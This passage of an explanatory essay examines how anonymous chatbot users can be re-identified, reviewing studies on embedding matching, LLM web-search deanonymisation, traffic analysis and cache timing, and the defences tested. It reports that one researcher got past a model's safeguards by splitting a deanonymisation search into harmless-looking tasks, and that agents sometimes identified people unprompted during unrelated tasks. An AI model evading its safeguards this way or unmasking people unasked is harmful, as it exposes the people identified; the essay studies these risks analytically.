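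Each coding test had only about 30 known users, so recognising one more or one fewer changes the result by roughly three percentage points. The WildChat tests had about 500 to 1,500 known users, but their identities are less certain. Pham and colleagues argue that splitting one person with two devices into two users can only make the attack look less successful. But two co-workers with the same browser and office connection might count as one user. A match between them would then count as a success, which could make the attack look more successful than it is.

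The study also assumes that the proxy is honest and hides when each prompt was sent. A dishonest proxy could tell the provider who Joan is. Even an honest proxy would reveal the times of her requests if it forwarded prompts immediately, and the provider could compare those times with her old habits.

A provider can also group anonymous chats by author without naming anyone. Pham and colleagues measured how well this works on a scale from 0 to 1, where the score is higher when an author's conversations are grouped together and other people's are kept out. Their methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on the coding chats and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, while simple baselines such as random groups scored 0.1 to 0.3. The groups contained many mistakes, but if one chat in a group includes Joan's address, the provider has a reason to look at the others, even though she paid for each of her chats with an unlinkable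 ticket.

### When the attacker can search public writing

A person with no chatbot history may still have published a thesis, argued on a forum or posted a CV. Language models can now search for these writings and compare them with an anonymous text, which used to take a skilled investigator hours.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify people from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. An AI interviewer had asked 125 scientists about their work, and 24 of the interviews appeared to mention a published project. Li used a language model with web search to look for the publications and found them for six of the 24 interviews. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

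Li got past the model's safeguards by splitting the search into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, repeated the search on 33 of these interviews and ran much larger tests on public accounts. In some tests, an agent searched the web. In others, a model summarised each person's posts, an embedding search produced a shortlist, and a stronger model compared the details and estimated its confidence. To have known answers to check against, the researchers chose people who had linked their own accounts, then removed the links before testing. They also split individual Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves.

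An attacker may have no named writing to compare with an anonymous peer review. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a method for finding other reviews by the same person. An embedding search first selects 2,000 candidates. A language model then compares them in groups of ten and keeps the two closest matches from each group, repeating this until a shortlist remains. The method runs this tournament five times with different groups and adds up the scores.

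| Study and task | Candidate pool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li: match scientists' interviews to publications | Public web | 6 of 24 |
| Lermen and colleagues: identify interviewed scientists | Public web | 9 of 33, plus 2 wrong |
| Lermen and colleagues: identify users of Hacker News, a technology forum | Public web | 226 of 338, plus 25 wrong |
| Lermen and colleagues: match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 accounts | 45% of 987 profiles, at 99% precision |
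| Lermen and colleagues: rejoin Reddit histories split by a one-year gap | 10,000 profiles | About a third of 5,000, at 99% precision |
| Zhang and Zhang: find another review by the same reviewer | About 27,000 to 75,500 reviews, depending on the year | In the top 5 for 28% of 25 cases, and the top 20 for 44% |
| Zhang and Zhang: find another post by the same blogger | Posts by 1,500 bloggers | In the top 5 for 74%, and the top 20 for 94% |

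Precision is the share of the attacker's matches that are correct, so 99 per cent precision means one mistake in every hundred matches.

The results for the interviews are less certain than those for the linked accounts, because nobody outside Anthropic had the correct identities to check against. Li and Lermen and colleagues had to judge whether each match was right. The peer-review test had only nine participants, and its 44 per cent success rate represents 11 cases. Finding a second anonymous review by the same person does not give the attacker a name, though the two reviews together may reveal more about the reviewer.

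People who link their forum account to LinkedIn were probably not trying to hide, so they may reveal more than Joan would in an anonymous chat. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate how many people the attack finds. The attack also found far more people when there was more shared information to match. In a test that matched Reddit users by the films they had discussed, it found 3 per cent of those with one film in common and 48 per cent of those with ten or more, at 90 per cent precision. A user who asks a chatbot one short question is more like the person with one film.

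Lermen and colleagues make a stronger claim about searches where most people have no match to find. If π is the proportion who do have one, they calculate precision as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot TPR}{\pi \cdot TPR + \pi \cdot FMR + (1-\pi) \cdot FPIR}$$

Here *TPR* is the share of people with a match whom the attack identifies correctly, and *FMR* is the share of people with a match whom it links to the wrong person. *FPIR* is the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. When only one person in 10,000 has a match, the attack could still identify an estimated 9 per cent of those who do, at 90 per cent precision.

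By this formula, the attack could then wrongly name at most about one unmatchable person in a million. The test included only 5,000 such people, far too few to establish such a low error rate even if the attack made no mistakes on them. The estimate shows that the attack can be very cautious, but it is weak evidence that the attack could find one anonymous writer in a whole population.

An AI agent may also identify someone when nobody asked it to. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes connected scattered clues to a person while doing an innocent task, and did so more often when asked directly. A provider that gave an agent anonymous chats to analyse for some other purpose could therefore learn names without trying to.

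### Why rewriting prompts barely helped

Joan could use a program to disguise her prompts before sending them. Pham and colleagues tested Open Anonymity's scrubber, which replaces names and places with labels and removes distinctive habits such as emoji and catchphrases. They also tested StyleRemix, which they set to rewrite every prompt formally and in the active voice. Neither meaningfully reduced the number of people the attacker recognised.

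Both programs are meant to preserve the meaning of the user's question so that she gets a useful answer. An embedding mostly captures that meaning. If Joan asks how "[ORG_1]" should record the tax on a wedding cake, the scrubber has removed her employer's name, but the question still reveals that she keeps a bakery's books.

Rewriting also looks weak when measured by the number of users recognised, because a program has to disguise all of a person's conversations to protect her. In the earlier example, if rewriting halved the chance of recognising Joan in each conversation from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the chance of recognising her at least once in 20 conversations would still be about 40 per cent.

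Heavier rewriting protected users little better and badly distorted their prompts. Pham and colleagues tried a method that randomly replaces words to give a mathematical privacy guarantee. The attacker still recognised about 40 to 50 per cent of the programmers, and a language model rated the rewritten chats an average of 1.6 out of 5 for preserving the user's meaning.

Pham and colleagues also designed a defence that targets the embedding. Their program leaves the original words of a conversation intact but adds a final message that falsely labels it as being about something unrelated, such as beekeeping. This shifts the embedding towards the false subject. It made grouping chats by author harder than the other defences did, but hardly changed how many people the attacker recognised. A provider that knew about the defence could look for the extra message and delete it.

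Li, Wen and Li (2026) got much better results from rewriting in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. They searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and found 53 people whom a web-searching agent could identify. Their program, AURA, uses a web-searching model to find details that could identify the speaker. It masks those details and writes vaguer replacements, then checks how much a model can still infer and how much useful information remains.

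| Treatment of the 53 interviews | Interviewees identified, depending on the attacking model |
|---|---|
| Standard software that removes names and similar details | 26 to 40 |
| An earlier language-model anonymiser | 10 to 12 |
| AURA, choosing details for each interview | 0 to 7 |

AURA kept about 72 to 76 per cent of the information that Li and colleagues measured. It probably did so well because it was tested against an attacker searching the web, who needs details specific enough to find a particular person, such as an unusual research method. A provider with Joan's old chats only needs the new ones to resemble them, so changing "a bakery" to "a small food business" may not hide her. Pham and colleagues did not test AURA, so its effect on their attack is unknown.

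AURA would also be awkward to use for live chats. It worked on finished interviews, while a chatbot user would need to disguise each message before sending it. The model that searches for identifying details also needs the original text, so if it runs on another company's computers, the user has given that text to the company.

### Length, timing and caches

Someone who cannot read a prompt may still learn from measurements a server can record, such as the length of the request and its answer, how soon the answer began and how quickly it arrived. In a reply to Crapis and Buterin's proposal for anonymous credits, a former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face argues that grouping requests by these measurements would link those from the same user, even though the cryptography keeps them separate, but presents no test of this. The claim seems doubtful for ordinary questions, because the length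 of an answer usually depends more on the question than on who asked it.

Shared caches are a more plausible way to link requests. To save work, a server may keep its calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same words. Suppose Joan's app puts the same page of personal instructions before every question. Each later request would reuse the calculations for that page, so the server's operator could link her requests to each other. This matters most on sealed hardware, where the operator should not be able to read the instructions.

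Another customer of the same server could also exploit the cache by guessing how someone's prompt began, sending the same opening and checking whether the answer started unusually quickly. The reply cites a flaw of this kind in vLLM, a program for running language models. Timing could distinguish cached from uncached requests about 99% of the time with an opening of only eight tokens. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.9.0, but the writer warns that any server with a shared cache can leak information this way unless its operator prevents it.

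The reply suggests selling answers in a few fixed sizes, of up to 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, with one price for each size. The provider would no longer need to send refunds, whose amounts reveal how long each answer was. Padding the answers to the full size would also hide differences in timing. The writer estimates that customers would pay 20 to 40 per cent more because they would not use everything they bought.

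### What an observer of encrypted traffic can learn

An internet provider can see the size and timing of the data packets in an encrypted chat, though it cannot read the text. Most chatbots send their answers a few words at a time, so the pattern of packets depends partly on the words. The Microsoft study *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether this pattern reveals the topic of a conversation.

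Researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They sent the questions to 28 models, recorded the encrypted answers and trained software to pick out the ones about money laundering. For 17 of the models, the best software scored above 97 per cent on a measure where 100 means perfect separation.

For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also projected that an observer could find 5 to 20 per cent of conversations about money laundering without any false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned that topic. This projection has the same weakness as the estimate by Lermen and colleagues. The test had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, so one false alarm would have reduced the projected precision from 100 per cent to under 20 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

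The attack reveals only the subject of a conversation, but an internet provider already knows whose connection it is watching, so a government could use the attack to find households that discuss a banned movement without asking the chatbot provider for anything. An anonymising proxy would not necessarily prevent this. If the proxy passes on each piece of the answer as it arrives, the observer may see much the same pattern of traffic between the proxy and the user's home.

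Chatbot providers can add random padding, send several words together or insert fake packets. These defences were unusually weak on GPT-4o mini, where each lowered the software's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 points. Even so, McDonald and Bar Or thought padding probably made the attack impractical with current methods. Sending several words together worked much better on most of the other models they tried. Fake packets lowered the score by 17 or 18 points on two models when the software looked only at packet sizes. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced defences by November 2025. Some other companies declined to, and several did not respond.

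The experiment tested only single questions on one subject, so it does not show how well an observer could follow a long conversation about several subjects. More exchanges might give the software more data, but they might also mix several subjects into one pattern.

### What removing account data still achieves

Supporters of anonymous access can reply that imperfect anonymity still makes tracing harder. An ordinary account links Joan to every chat she has stored. Without one, the provider has to compare texts, and may find one of her conversations along with many from other people. Police who wanted her chats would have to ask the provider to make that comparison, which is a much bigger request than asking for an existing record.

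This reply is persuasive for routine searches and large-scale surveillance, but less so for a determined attempt to identify one person. The prices in these studies are so low that cost alone will not protect someone a government particularly wants to find. An investigator who already suspects three people also has a far easier task than one searching among 89,000, and can check a match against other evidence. Removing account data is worthwhile for the activist, but she should still avoid mentioning details she has published elsewhere.

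Anonymous access protects people best if the provider has no earlier chats linked to their names. Without such chats, the attack by Pham and colleagues cannot correctly name a person. It can only group her chats together or mistake her for somebody else. Someone who expects to need anonymity is better off starting with it, because switching after years of ordinary use leaves the provider with many old chats to compare with the new ones. Deleting the old chats would help if the provider really erased them, so short retention periods are useful even to people who have already stopped using their accounts.

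Wrong matches create a risk for people who never use an anonymous service, because the attacker attributes a stranger's chat to one of the provider's known users. Joan could come under suspicion for someone else's questions about poisons because she once asked a similar question for a detective novel. Her account would make her easy to find, and she would have trouble proving that she had not written the anonymous chat.

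The same uncertainty limits how well a provider could use this method to control abuse. It might compare newcomers' prompts with those of people it has banned. If the WildChat rates applied, it would recognise about one returning abuser in ten and wrongly turn away one innocent newcomer in ten. Since most newcomers are presumably innocent, most of the people it turned away would be too.
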